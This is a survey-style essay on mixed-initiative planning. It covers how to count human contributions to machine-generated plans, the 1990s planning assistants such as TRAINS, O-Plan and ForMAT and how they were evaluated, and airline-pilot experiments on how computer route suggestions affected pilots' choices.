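# Mixed-initiative planning systems and what humans contributed to machine-generated plans

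## What mixed-initiative planning is and how a human contribution can be counted

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer can each take the lead in proposing or changing parts of a plan. Researchers have built such systems for moving freight, routing aircraft, scheduling factories and planning a Mars rover's daily activities, and the arrangement has returned with AI agents that draft a task list and show it to the user before starting work. The usual argument for it is that a computer can work through far more combinations than a person can, while a person knows things about the situation that nobody wrote into the program. It is hard to say how much of the plan people supply without first deciding what counts as a contribution.

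### From closed box to dialogue

An automated planner is a program that takes a description of the starting situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal and returns it, often with times attached. An optimising planner also has an objective function, a formula that scores plans by a measure such as total distance or fuel. In an example from *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017), someone wants to cook a three-course menu within a fixed time, and the planner works out which preparatory steps the menu needs and in what order.

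That scheme does not require a person between input and output. If the planner has a correct model of the world, the whole goal, and all the preferences, it can compute the best plan, and interrupting the search can only make the result worse. This is largely why users of early planners typed in a problem, waited, and got a plan they could only accept or reject.

*A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Optimization Systems* (Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, 2005) describes several ways a model can omit a feature of the real problem. The modellers may forget the feature until they see a "solution" that violates it. The modelling language may be unable to express it, or it may be so specific that writing out all its variants would be impractical. The model can also omit the user's preferences. The software could interview the user beforehand, but Behnke and colleagues point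 out that such an interview is long, makes no visible progress on the plan, and may produce contradictory answers. Some preferences only come up once planning is under way.

Their remedy, which the field shares, is to treat planning as a dialogue. The planner shows a plan, which may be unfinished. The person objects or asks for something else, and the planner revises it. In the dinner example, the planner proposes a cream sauce and the cook refuses. The planner might switch to béchamel, which keeps the new plan close to the old one, or to a sauce made from stock. Making fresh stock would take too long, so the planner would have to add a trip to the supermarket, which the cook never mentioned. The planning assistants of the 1990s, such as TRAINS and TRIPS, worked roughly this way.

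"Mixed initiative" is also used in interface design, with a somewhat different meaning. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses software assistants that offer help unasked. Its test case was LookOut, a program that read the email message a user had open, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

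Horvitz drew up twelve principles for such software. It should offer automation only where that is better than doing the job by hand, allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, time its interruptions according to the user's attention, and weigh likely benefits against likely harms before acting. It should ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt, let the user start or stop it directly, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and do less when it is less certain. It should also let the user refine its output, behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from the user's behaviour.

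The software can decide whether to act by comparing the expected utilities of acting and waiting. If p is the probability that the user has the goal in question, acting has an expected utility of p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal), and waiting has p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal). The two are equal at a threshold, p*, and the software should act only when p is above it. In an invented example, help that the user wanted scores 1 and its absence 0.6, while an unwanted intrusion scores 0.3 and undisturbed work 0.9. Acting gains 0.4 if the user has the goal and loses 0.6 if not, so p* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6.

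A designer can use that calculation to decide when the computer should intervene, but not to determine whose idea the resulting plan was. Kirkpatrick and colleagues exclude assistants like LookOut from their definition because such software does chores that the user could do just as well. They define a mixed-initiative optimisation system as one where the contributions of person and computer interleave, converge on a solution to a single problem, and differ in kind. In 2005, they also complained that researchers had neither clear metrics of progress nor conventional protocols for evaluating a new system.

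### Five kinds of contribution

A person working with a planner can do five things to a plan. A log or screen recording can show all five if it records who made each change and when.

| Contribution | What the person does | What to count in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Origination | Puts forward an alternative, complete or in outline, that the machine had not already shown | Alternatives that first appear in the person's input |
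| Steering | Sets a goal, constraint, priority or area to work on, and the machine fills in the plan | Instructions of this sort, and whether the next machine plan differs |
| Editing | Changes parts of a plan that the machine has already drafted | Steps reworded, added, deleted or moved, as a share of the draft |
| Selection | Picks one of two or more alternatives on display | Choices, with the author of each option |
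| Ratification | Accepts a machine-drafted plan without changing it or putting forward another | Acceptances with no edit and no rival plan since the draft appeared |

Selection gets its own row because it is easily mistaken for authorship. A person who picks the best of three machine plans has made a decision but supplied none of the plans. Experimenters have long favoured this set-up. Johnson and Raab (2003) observe in *Take The First* that decision research often gives people the alternatives, and so neglects how people come up with them.

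The counts can give different results for the same edits, as an invented example shows. A relief agency has to get medicine from a port to an inland town, and the planner drafts a 12-step plan that uses the coast road. User A rewords two steps, deletes one and adds one. By number of changes, A has altered a third of the plan, but the truck still takes the coast road and A's origination score is zero.

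User B looks at the same draft and types a single line: send it by rail to the junction and truck it from there. The planner fills in 12 new steps and B accepts them all. B has written no steps and edited none, yet the plan that goes ahead is B's alternative. An edit count puts A far above B, an origination count puts B above A, and neither count contains an error. Edits measure how much of the text the person changed. Origination measures whether the person brought in an option that was not on the table. (Nor does either measure value: A's one added step might be the cold box without which the medicine spoils.)

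User C tells the planner to avoid the coastal bridge but never names a route. The planner finds an inland road that C had not thought of. Both deserve credit, because the planner would have kept to the coast without C's constraint, and C would not have had a route without the planner's search. A fair log would record one act of steering by C and one alternative that the planner generated in response.

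C's share of the credit depends on how many options the constraint left open. If the planner had 20 workable routes and the bridge ban leaves one, C has nearly named it. If 15 remain, most of the credit for finding this one belongs to the machine's search. The cook who turns down the cream sauce is in C's position. Where the software still runs, running the planner again without the constraint is a useful check. If it returns the same route, the constraint did not change the plan.

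All this assumes that a scorer can tell a new alternative from a variation on an old one, which is harder than it sounds. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes how a group at the University of Oklahoma had to solve this problem before it could measure anything. The group pooled the ideas of many people who had worked on the same question and sorted them into a tree, with generic solutions as the limbs and variations on them as the branches. For a campus parking shortage, a high-rise garage and an underground one are branches of the same limb, building new facilities, while moving classes to other hours sits on a different limb. If someone turns the high-rise into an underground garage, that person is credited with one new alternative if the scorer counts branches, but none if the scorer counts limbs. An origination figure therefore means little unless readers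 know which were counted.

### What the levels-of-automation scales separate

In 1978, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. It runs from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the person. Near the bottom, the scale separates generating options from choosing among them. At level 2, the computer supplies the options and the person picks one. Further up, the computer also recommends an option. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6, the person has only a limited time to veto it.

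On this scale, the machine does the generating from the second level up. The levels above that differ mostly in who chooses and whether anyone consults the person. No level covers the case where a person proposes and a computer criticises.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divide automation by function into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely in another. The scheme is finer overall but coarser where it matters here, because decision selection includes both generating alternatives and choosing among them. A later taxonomy of human-computer collaboration, which researchers applied to missile planning, scores the generator's role separately. A level of automation also describes a system's design, and users may never make the proposals their software allows.

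### How many alternatives people produce unaided

Whether one alternative per session is few or many depends on what people come up with without a machine. The best-known figures come from the parking problem. Students played representatives to the university's parking committee and wrote down every action that came to mind, with no time limit. The typical student produced 11.2 actions. When other participants rated the ideas, 4.4 of those 11.2 had positive value and about 2.5 scored above 45, on a scale where the best idea scored 100. The pooled tree held 25 actions that scored above 45. Only 7% of students thought of the top-rated idea, which was to improve the local trolley and bus services. The high-rise garage, which the student newspaper had been giving a lot of publicity, occurred to 63%.

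In a follow-up, Gettys and colleagues found that paying people hardly helped. They offered one group up to a dollar for each good action and another group 50 cents for each action of any kind. The group paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid control group, and the group paid for quantity did somewhat better, but participants still produced two or three good actions each. They also underestimated how many good solutions they had missed, with median guesses of 2.5 to 3 when the true figure was above 20. Gettys compared this to high blood pressure, which sufferers can't feel. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues published the work in a psychology journal in 1987 as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

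This standard is hard to meet because it compares one person's ideas with the pooled ideas of a whole group. But people with exceptional scores for divergent thinking (the ability to give many different answers to an open question) did far better than the rest, and the best of them came close to the pooled total.

Knowing the subject may also help, but the evidence is unclear. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting good graduate students. They averaged 26 distinct actions each, ranging from 11 to 63, compared with about 12 in the earlier parking study. Another week to think about the problem yielded only 2.3 more ideas per person. The same graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem where their expertise helped little or not at all, and they scored about twice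 as high on a test of divergent thinking. Engelmann and Gettys called the effect of expertise "unsettled".

People working together can also find less than they would by working separately and pooling their results. In a related Oklahoma task, people listed the subjects a student might be majoring in, given the classes the student took. One person's list contained the right answer with an average probability of 0.335, compared with 0.427 for four people in discussion and 0.540 for the pooled lists of four people working alone. Discussion therefore produced less than half the improvement over one person that pooling did. These were human partners doing a diagnosis task, so the figures do not carry over directly to a planner and its user, but they are a reason not to assume that a joint session yields the sum of what each side would have found.

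Experienced people often generate no alternatives. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed fire commanders about difficult, non-routine incidents. Fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points they examined showed any sign that the commander had compared options. At over 80%, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the typical response. The interviews relied on memory, so commanders may have left out options they weighed for only a second or two, but the gap between the two figures is large.

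In chess, researchers can check whether the first option a player thinks of is any good. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) reported findings that favoured fast, intuitive choices. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 players, including grandmasters. Each player had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 more to list other candidates, and four minutes to choose one. According to *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026), those players listed about three moves, often chose their first, and listed better moves before worse ones.

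When Raab and colleagues repeated the test with 92 players who were weaker on average, the pattern held only in part. These players listed 2.2 moves and kept their first in 37.3% of cases, and the first was not significantly better than the later ones. Raab and colleagues had expected stronger players to list fewer moves, but the correlations were in the opposite direction. Each player listed about two moves, but the 92 together chose between 11 and 19 different "best" moves in each of the four positions. Gettys had found a similar gap between one student and the pool.

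The fire commanders are a difficult case for scoring a planning session. If an expert glances at the machine's plan and accepts it because it matches the first one that came to mind, the record will show one ratification and no origination, the same as for a user who accepted the plan without thinking. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to record the person's own plan before the machine shows its draft.

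## Planning assistants of the 1990s and how they were tested

The American military paid for much of the early research on mixed-initiative planning, and most of the problems it studied involved transport. In 1989 ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory began a joint programme on planning and scheduling, and the Gulf War soon provided an urgent example. Planners of a large deployment have to decide which units and supplies go by ship and which by air, through which ports and in what order, then redo much of the plan when a port becomes congested.

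At the programme's workshop in February 1994, Smith and Lassila (1994), in *Toward the Development of Flexible Mixed-Initiative Scheduling Tools*, presented DITOPS, a transport scheduler whose user could inspect and change the schedule on a graphical display. They argued that problems of this size would force people to work on whole tasks and groups of movements, since nobody could handle every movement singly. Transport also mattered to the choice between strategies, the subject of SRI International's *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (1996). (A COA, or course of action, is one candidate plan that a military staff compares with others. Programs that generate them for army staffs have a history of their own.)

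Four designs from this period show how differently a planner's builders could divide the work.

### Planning by conversation: TRAINS and TRIPS

At the University of Rochester, James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues wanted an assistant that a freight manager could talk to while assigning cargo to trains, scheduling shipments, and revising the plan when something went wrong. TRAINS-95, the version they finished in 1995, handled only the choice of routes. The user saw a map of 27 cities in the eastern United States and Canada with three engines on it, and had to get a train to each of three listed cities. Any engine could go to any of the three.

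A speech recogniser transcribed the user's speech, and a second program corrected the recogniser's recurring errors. A parser sorted the words into speech acts, such as a confirmation, a request or a suggestion. The next component interpreted each speech act in the context of the conversation, since a fragment like "to Avon" could extend a route or name a new destination. A problem solver then changed the plan, and a route planner filled in the cities between those the user had named. The system then showed the result on the map for the user to accept, reject or amend.

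The Rochester group deliberately made the route planner weak because they wanted the simplest task that still needed both the user and the machine. The planner could not find a route of more than four hops unless the user named a city along the way, and when it found several routes it chose one at random. An ordinary shortest-path program would solve a 27-city map at once, and the user would only have to read out the destinations.

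The group published one session with a user who had tried the system a few times before. The user asked for a train from Detroit to Washington. That was too far for the planner, so the system asked for a route, and the user suggested Toledo and Pittsburgh. The system drew the route and reported delays at two cities on it. The user said no and asked to go via Cincinnati, but the recogniser transcribed "no" as "now" and missed "Cincinnati". Because the plan already had the engine leaving Detroit, the problem solver treated the reply as a correction to avoid the delays and computed a detour. The user accepted the detour and did not mention Cincinnati again.

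The other two routes were settled more simply. The system asked how to get from Montreal to Lexington, and the user said via Detroit. It asked how to get from Albany to Milwaukee, and the user said via Buffalo, then changed this to Syracuse and Buffalo after seeing the result. Over the whole session, the user made five route suggestions, including the final change, and the system made one, the detour. But the system had asked for a route all three times because the planner needed one. The finished plan does not include Cincinnati, so a scorer who looked only at the final routes would miss an alternative that the user had suggested and the system had failed to recognize.

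The guess about the detour was deliberate. The designers thought users would find it easier to correct a poor plan than to keep explaining a perfect one, so when an utterance was ambiguous, the system chose one interpretation and relied on the user to object if it was wrong.

Ferguson, Allen and colleagues (1996), in *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System*, called the next version a prototype mixed-initiative planning assistant. It used realistic distances and travel times, and users could modify routes. Its successor, TRIPS, planned for emergencies such as evacuating people from an island. Allen and Ferguson (2002), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, describe a later stage of this work, which placed a separate problem-solving layer between the conversation and the automated planners so that the user and the system could build a plan piece by piece. They report that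 untrained users were able to develop plans for a simple evacuation.

### O-Plan: both parties constrain the same plan

O-Plan, from the University of Edinburgh, let a person and a machine work on the same set of partial plans without conversing. In *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan*, Tate treats an unfinished plan as a set of constraints on the ways it could still be completed. Both the person and the machine add constraints, and sometimes relax them, until a plan is complete. The architecture gives neither priority over the other.

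The plan has an agenda, a list of everything that still needs attention. A controller picks an item from the agenda and sends it to a module that can handle it, for instance by expanding a task into smaller steps. Other programs then check the consequences for time, resources and conditions. They never make planning decisions. If they find a conflict, they report it to whoever made the change or add it to the agenda, and the cycle repeats.

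The user acts as another module in this cycle and can request a turn to intervene. The system can also prompt the user for a decision. Suppose the plan needs a truck, but none has been chosen. The user can rank the available trucks, rule some out, or pick one. The system works out the consequences and saves the excluded trucks as a separate alternative so that the search can return to them. The user makes these choices in a "what if" copy of the plan and can discard them without affecting the original.

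Tate described working styles ranging from a person laying out the plan while the machine fills in details to a machine doing everything and occasionally asking a question. The menu he specified for the user was much more limited. It offered views of the plan and the world, a choice of values for open variables, a way to break into the system (with a warning that this could damage the plan), and an exit. Flexible plan editing was an eventual aim. In this report's terms, choosing a truck to fill an open variable is selection and ruling out some trucks is steering, and neither adds a new alternative. The design allowed a person to originate a plan, but the first set of controls gave little help with doing so.

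### Advice to a planner

Karen Myers of SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote in *Domain Metatheories* (2000) that AI planners had seen little use outside research largely because they were "black boxes" that users could hardly influence. Users wanted a say partly because they believed human creativity and experience were essential to good plans, and partly because they came to understand a plan by helping to make it.

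Myers's planner is hierarchical. It has a library of methods for breaking a large task into smaller ones, and it applies them repeatedly until only basic actions remain. Myers adds features to each method that distinguish it from others for the same task, such as travel by air, land or water. She also gives each object that a method uses a role, such as carrier or destination. Users can then refer to these features and roles when they give advice before planning starts.

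Advice about roles specifies what to use or avoid in a given capacity, for example staying in three-star hotels with private bathrooms while on holiday in Scotland. Advice about methods specifies how to do a task, for example by finding a package bicycle tour that starts in Athens, or by not flying between cities less than 200 miles apart. The software translates each piece of advice into a constraint, and during the search the planner considers only the methods and objects that comply. Under strict enforcement, the planner returns no plan if it cannot satisfy all the advice at once. Myers also worked on versions that relax some of the advice.

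Users can steer the planner a great deal through advice, but advice only narrows the choice among methods already in the library. A traveller can forbid short flights, for example, but cannot propose a ferry that nobody modelled.

Myers noted that in systems like TRIPS and O-Plan, users who wanted substantially different options had to specify the differences and keep track of the results themselves. She and a colleague therefore added a layer to the planner that generates the variety automatically. It ranks features on scales such as comfort and affordability. To get two contrasting plans, the software splits each scale into a high and a low part, then biases one search towards cheap, uncomfortable choices and the other towards expensive, comfortable ones. With more splits, it can produce more plans. The biases only change the order in which the planner tries options, so they rule nothing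 out. Myers reports that in experiments the method reliably produced meaningfully different plans.

Those experiments examined the plans. In this part of the system, the user can choose the scales and then chooses among the results. The more easily a machine can supply varied options, the less reason a person has to invent one. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) describe SRI's later system PASSAT, by contrast, as a plan-authoring tool in which users construct and modify the plan themselves, drawing on a library of templates as much or as little as they like.

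### Reusing old plans: ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy

Veloso and Mulvehill built a system around the observation that human planners rely heavily on past plans. They joined two existing programs, which exchanged messages while the user worked. The first, ForMAT, stored plans that users had built, let a user search and browse them, and offered some tools for analysing what a plan would do. The second, Prodigy/Analogy, was an automated planner that could plan from scratch or adapt an old plan.

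To adapt old plans, Prodigy/Analogy relied on a record of why each step was there. In an invented example, an old deployment plan sends a guard unit ahead because the airfield was not secure, but a new mission uses an airfield that friendly troops already hold. A program that stores only the steps will copy the guard unit into the new plan, while one that also stores the reason can suggest leaving it out. ForMAT's users did not normally write down such reasons, so the joint system had them state their objectives and link them to one another, which the planner could then match against its records.

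The user could supply objectives, an old plan to start from, and changes to that plan, and the machine could propose adaptations. Contributions are hard to count because some of the material comes from neither the user nor the machine. For example, an officer might retrieve a plan that a colleague wrote two years earlier, and the program might then trim it. A fair log would have to credit the case library separately and record who found the case, since picking the right precedent from a large store may be most of the planning work.

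### What the Rochester trials measured

Most of the published user trials of these systems tested TRAINS. For TRAINS-95, the Rochester group recruited 16 undergraduates from computer science courses, none of whom had used the system. Each watched a tutorial of under two and a half minutes, practised briefly, and did five routing tasks. Half started with speech and half with the keyboard. They alternated between the two over the first four tasks and chose which to use for the fifth. The researchers measured how long each plan took to make and how long the trains would take to travel the planned routes.

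Participants solved problems by speech in 68% of the time they took by keyboard, and the plans were of similar quality, although the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. Twelve of the 16 participants chose speech for the last task. Participants missed the stated goals in seven of the 80 tasks, always when using speech. In three of the seven, the user misread what the system had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the system proposed an inefficient route, the user rejected it, and recognition errors turned the rejection into an acceptance. When the user then tried to improve the route, the system treated each suggestion as an extension of it and sent the train past its destination.

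In at least four sessions, a person objected to the machine's route and tried to get a better one, and the results table listed the session as a failure. That scoring was right for the group's purpose, which was to find out whether ordinary people could plan by talking to a computer. The trial compared speech with typing. It was not designed to show what the person added, and it had no condition in which either people or a competent route planner worked alone.

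The second trial, reported in Stent and Allen's *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation* (1997), came closer to the question by accident. In November 1996, 16 new participants, mostly undergraduates, attempted the same five tasks. Half of them could see the speech recogniser's output, and about half of each participant's tasks ran with extra software for repairing garbled sentences. Each participant's first task counted as practice, which left 64 dialogues.

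Neither variation made a statistically significant difference. Times were faster with the repair software on four of the five tasks, but they varied greatly, and Stent and Allen concluded that such an experiment needed at least 100 people. Their one clear result concerned the difficulty of changing a route already in the plan, which they had not set out to test.

Participants missed the goals in 17 of the 64 dialogues, not counting those in which the system crashed. In seven of these, they had met every goal but then undid the solution while trying to change a route. One person finished a task in two minutes, then spent almost seven more trying to change a single route. People would ask for a change in five or six different ways, and the system would carry out none of them. A bug, which the group later fixed, caused part of the trouble. Some of it also came from users who changed their minds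 about an earlier route without any verbal sign that they had gone back to it.

Comments from TRAINS participants are the best evidence from these projects that people wanted to contribute more than the software let them. One participant complained of trouble getting the system to change a route, sometimes after noticing a better path and sometimes because the system had picked the worst one possible. Several asked for a way to cancel an earlier route. A count of successful edits would miss almost everything these people tried to contribute, so a usable log has to include the requests that the system rejected or misinterpreted.

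The tasks also seem to have left participants little to invent. Stent and Allen observed that completed solutions to the same task mostly looked alike, and that most participants were content to finish without looking for the best plan. The practice sentences may have influenced participants too. They included "Don't go through Scranton" and a request to go through Atlanta instead, so participants had seen how to make a counterproposal before they had any reason to. Critics of the first trial had already suggested that such sentences might have primed people. Stent and Allen doubted it because the list also contained questions, yet fewer than half the participants ever asked one.

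Stent and Allen left a sixth, more open task out of the main results. Seven trains stood in different cities, and the participant had to bring as many as possible to Scranton, with no route over 25 hours and no stretch of track used twice. Only two of the 16 participants managed this within the rules. Very few asked the system how long a route would take, which was the only way to know whether it met the limit. Stent and Allen attributed the successes to luck and most of the failures to careless reading of the instructions. Some participants had also stopped asking questions because the system had not understood their earlier ones.

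### Programs that steer plans, and people who change goals

Paul Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts studied plans that were already under way. *Toward a Plan Steering Agent* (Oates and Cohen, 1994) addresses schedule maintenance in transport, where a plan can start to go wrong and reach its goals too slowly or not at all. The group's software agent monitored the plan, detected or predicted such problems, and modified the plan to work around them.

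Oates and Cohen use "steering" for what the program does to the plan, whereas the term usually refers to a person directing the program. They report that the agent improved throughput significantly with limited knowledge of transport and simple rules of thumb. This result is controlled and has a clear measure, but it concerns the agent's repairs and doesn't measure what a human partner would add. Measuring that would require running the same troubled schedules with the agent alone, with a person alone and with both, and recording who first proposed each repair.

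Michael Cox and Chen Zhang later tested two ways of presenting an automated planner to its user. One presented planning as a search, in which the user directed the planner's choices among possible actions. The other presented it as managing goals, which the user could set, assign resources to and revise when conditions changed. Cox and Zhang reported that many users did better with the second.

A hypothetical case suggests why. A relief agency has four trucks but needs six to supply three towns by Friday. No workable plan exists, so a user who can only direct the search will never find one. If the user can revise the goals, they may decide that one town can wait until Sunday, and the planner then finds a schedule quickly. The planner had no authority to make that decision and probably lacked the information to do so. The result favours letting people revise the goals, but it concerns only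 performance. A good score does not show whether the user had a plan in mind or only loosened the problem until the machine could solve it.

### What a demonstration can establish

Most of the evidence for the other designs comes from demonstrations. *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols* (Drabble and Tate, 1995) describes O-Plan's facilities and presents a mixed-initiative demonstration. *O-Plan Project Evaluation Experiments and Results* (Drabble, Tate and Dalton, 1995) uses the term "demonstration experiment" for work such as generating plans from one of the military programme's scenarios. Running a planner on a realistic scenario is a serious test of whether it can represent and solve the problem, but it does not show how an officer who did not build the system would use it.

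One session is enough to show that a person could put a route of their own into a joint plan, as the TRAINS user did by proposing Toledo and Pittsburgh. Measuring how often people do so requires counting all the occasions on which they could have proposed something, including those on which they just said yes. It also requires users whom the developers did not pick or coach. The Rochester group remarked that sample dialogues in papers like theirs were usually made up to show a system at its best, and chose to print a messy one instead, but it was still one dialogue out of many.

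This problem remained a decade later. In the preface to Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005), *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, the organisers admitted that few successful systems had been deployed. In the same volume, Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that most recent evaluations had aimed to show that mixed-initiative systems can be advantageous. They added that how these systems improved performance remained poorly understood.

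None of the projects described here appears to have published a count of how many proposals came from people and how many from the machine. Tate mentions that every change to an O-Plan plan passed through modules that could record who was responsible for it, and that some versions of the Edinburgh planners had done so. These records were meant to let the system undo or relax decisions later, but they would also have made it possible to count human and machine proposals.

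Stent and Allen suggested going back to the Rochester dialogues to measure how much time people spent modifying routes, which would have been a first step toward counting edits. Counting original proposals in the same dialogues would require allowing for how the tasks were designed. Each of the five tasks included a route of more than four hops, which the deliberately weakened planner of TRAINS-95 could not find until the user named a city on the way. Every task therefore required at least one human suggestion, and only suggestions beyond that one could show how much people chose to contribute.

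## Flight-planning experiments on when the computer makes its suggestion

The Rochester trials compared ways of communicating with a planner that did the same share of the work for everyone. Testing whether a machine's proposals change the plans people make requires giving similar people the same problems and varying the machine's part. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes such an experiment with 30 airline pilots.

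En-route flight planning means changing an aircraft's route after take-off, often because of weather, but sometimes because an airport has closed or a passenger has fallen ill. The planner has to weigh safety, fuel, time and comfort, and much of the information is a forecast. A computer can search the possible routes quickly, but its answer depends on its model of the weather. The researchers were interested in brittleness, a program's tendency to give poor answers in situations its designers did not foresee. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, who should notice bad answers. The researchers wanted to know whether people still looked carefully at the data and at other routes once a computer had suggested one.

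### Three versions of one tool

The pilots used a program called the Flight-Planning Testbed. Smith, Layton and McCoy designed it after analysing how five airline crews worked in a simulator, as they report in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. The other showed the route segment by segment and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (Layton, Smith and colleagues, 1992) reports that the program recorded everything the pilots did and that the pilots thought aloud as they worked.

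In the sketching-only version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigational fix after another. Fixes are the named points that connect published airways, or jet routes. The computer then worked out altitudes, fuel and times, but did not propose routes.

The constraints version added a tool that let pilots set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation they would accept, then ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools, and a computer-generated route was already on the screen when each case began. The computer had found that route by allowing no turbulence or precipitation. Under the instructions, these pilots could accept the suggestion, keep the original route "or develop your own".

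Pilots who could only sketch therefore had to come up with every alternative themselves. Pilots with the constraints tool could instead guide the computer's search, and those in the automatic group saw a route drafted by the computer before they had done anything. Every pilot could sketch, so the software never prevented anyone from proposing a route.

The 30 participants, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account by Smith, McCoy and colleagues for NASA, gives the range as 1,200 to 28,000 hours. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version and spent about half of each three-hour session on training. They found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and his flying or computer experience.

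Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made each choice.

| Case and result | Sketching only | Constraints tool | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1: worked out more than one class of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: went north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
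| 2: worked out more than one class of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: worked out more than one class of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4: went north, the shorter way | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4: worked out more than one class of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

A "class" is a general direction, such as north or south of a storm, and corresponds to a limb in Gettys's trees of ideas. A route counted only if it was on the screen as an actual flight plan. The computer's own route appears to have counted too. If so, pilots in the automatic group started each case with one class and needed only one more to appear in the table, while sketchers had to draw two.

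### Why the sketchers kept further from the storm

In the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook met a line of thunderstorms too tall for the aircraft to fly over, and the only gap was due to close. All 30 pilots decided to go north. Nine of the ten pilots in each machine-assisted group took the computer's northern route, but only two of the sketchers did. Six sketchers chose a northern route further from the storm.

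Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a single junction on the map. Pilots drawing a northern route had to choose between two legs after a particular fix, one that began turning south towards the destination and one that stayed north of the storm for longer. When they zoomed in to choose, they saw that the leg turning south passed near the edge of the forecast storm. They then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong and the storm moved further north or east, and they took the longer leg. Some voiced this concern aloud while drawing.

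Eighteen of the 20 pilots in the other groups did not examine that junction closely. They looked at the computer's route on the national map, saw that it avoided the storm, and accepted it. Only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group even displayed the jet routes, compared with nine in the constraints group and all ten sketchers.

The researchers considered both the computer's route and the wider ones reasonable. Sketching had a disadvantage even here, because two sketchers left the original route later than they should have and used more fuel as a result. The researchers had predicted in general terms that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertainty. They had not realised that the prediction applied to this case, and admitted that they had overlooked the uncertain forecast much as the pilots had.

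The pilots' remarks also give some indication of whose idea a route was. One pilot in the constraints group looked at the radar and said that he wanted to go north. He then asked the computer for a route, which he said "looks like about what I would have in mind". In a count of who originated what, he would get credit for the direction and the computer for the exact path. If the count used only the routes drawn on the screen, he would get credit for neither. A pilot in the automatic group took the same route, but he began by comparing the computer's figures with those for the original plan. Without the recordings of what they said, the two decisions would look much the same.

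### What sketching could cost

The second case favoured the computer. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, faced a solid line of storms that it could pass on either side. The two detours were about equally long, although the southern one looked shorter because the southern storm cell looked smaller. The northern detour was better because it had tailwinds, while the southern one had headwinds.

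Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose southern ones, while 19 of the 20 pilots with machine help chose northern ones. The southern routes burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who sketched never opened the wind map, and one of the pilots who chose a southern route drew only that route, checked it for turbulence and accepted it. Some pilots did not know how to read the wind charts, so having the wind map open did not necessarily help.

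Eight of the ten sketchers had worked out routes on both sides of the storm, compared with five in the constraints group and four in the automatic group, though these differences were not statistically significant. At least two of the four sketchers who went south must therefore have done so even though they also had a northern route, the better kind, on the screen, with fuel and time figures for both.

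Machine-assisted pilots did better because they followed the computer's route north, not because they studied the wind more carefully. Only three of the ten in the constraints group displayed the winds, compared with seven sketchers. Their success was partly luck, since the constraints tool searched for the shortest acceptable route, not the quickest. If a southern detour had been slightly shorter, the computer would presumably have sent them into the headwinds.

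### A poor suggestion that survived comparison

The researchers chose the third case because the computer's suggestion was poor. Using real weather data, they had pilots plan a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through storms scattered over a large area. Some storms rose to 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's 33,000-foot limit. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When set to allow no turbulence or precipitation, it returned an eastern route that passed between two severe storms and very close to the predicted position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and the two severe storms could have merged. When set to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, it returned a western route, which the researchers thought was better.

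Four pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, as did three in the constraints group and one sketcher. In the constraints group, a small difference in the constraints a pilot set could change whether he first saw an eastern or a western route. One pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, received the western route, and took it. Another allowed neither and received the eastern route, but then drew a western one himself and chose that.

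Surprisingly, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one class of route, compared with five sketchers and three in the constraints group. This difference was statistically significant. At least three of the four who accepted the bad suggestion had therefore put a different kind of route on the screen before accepting it.

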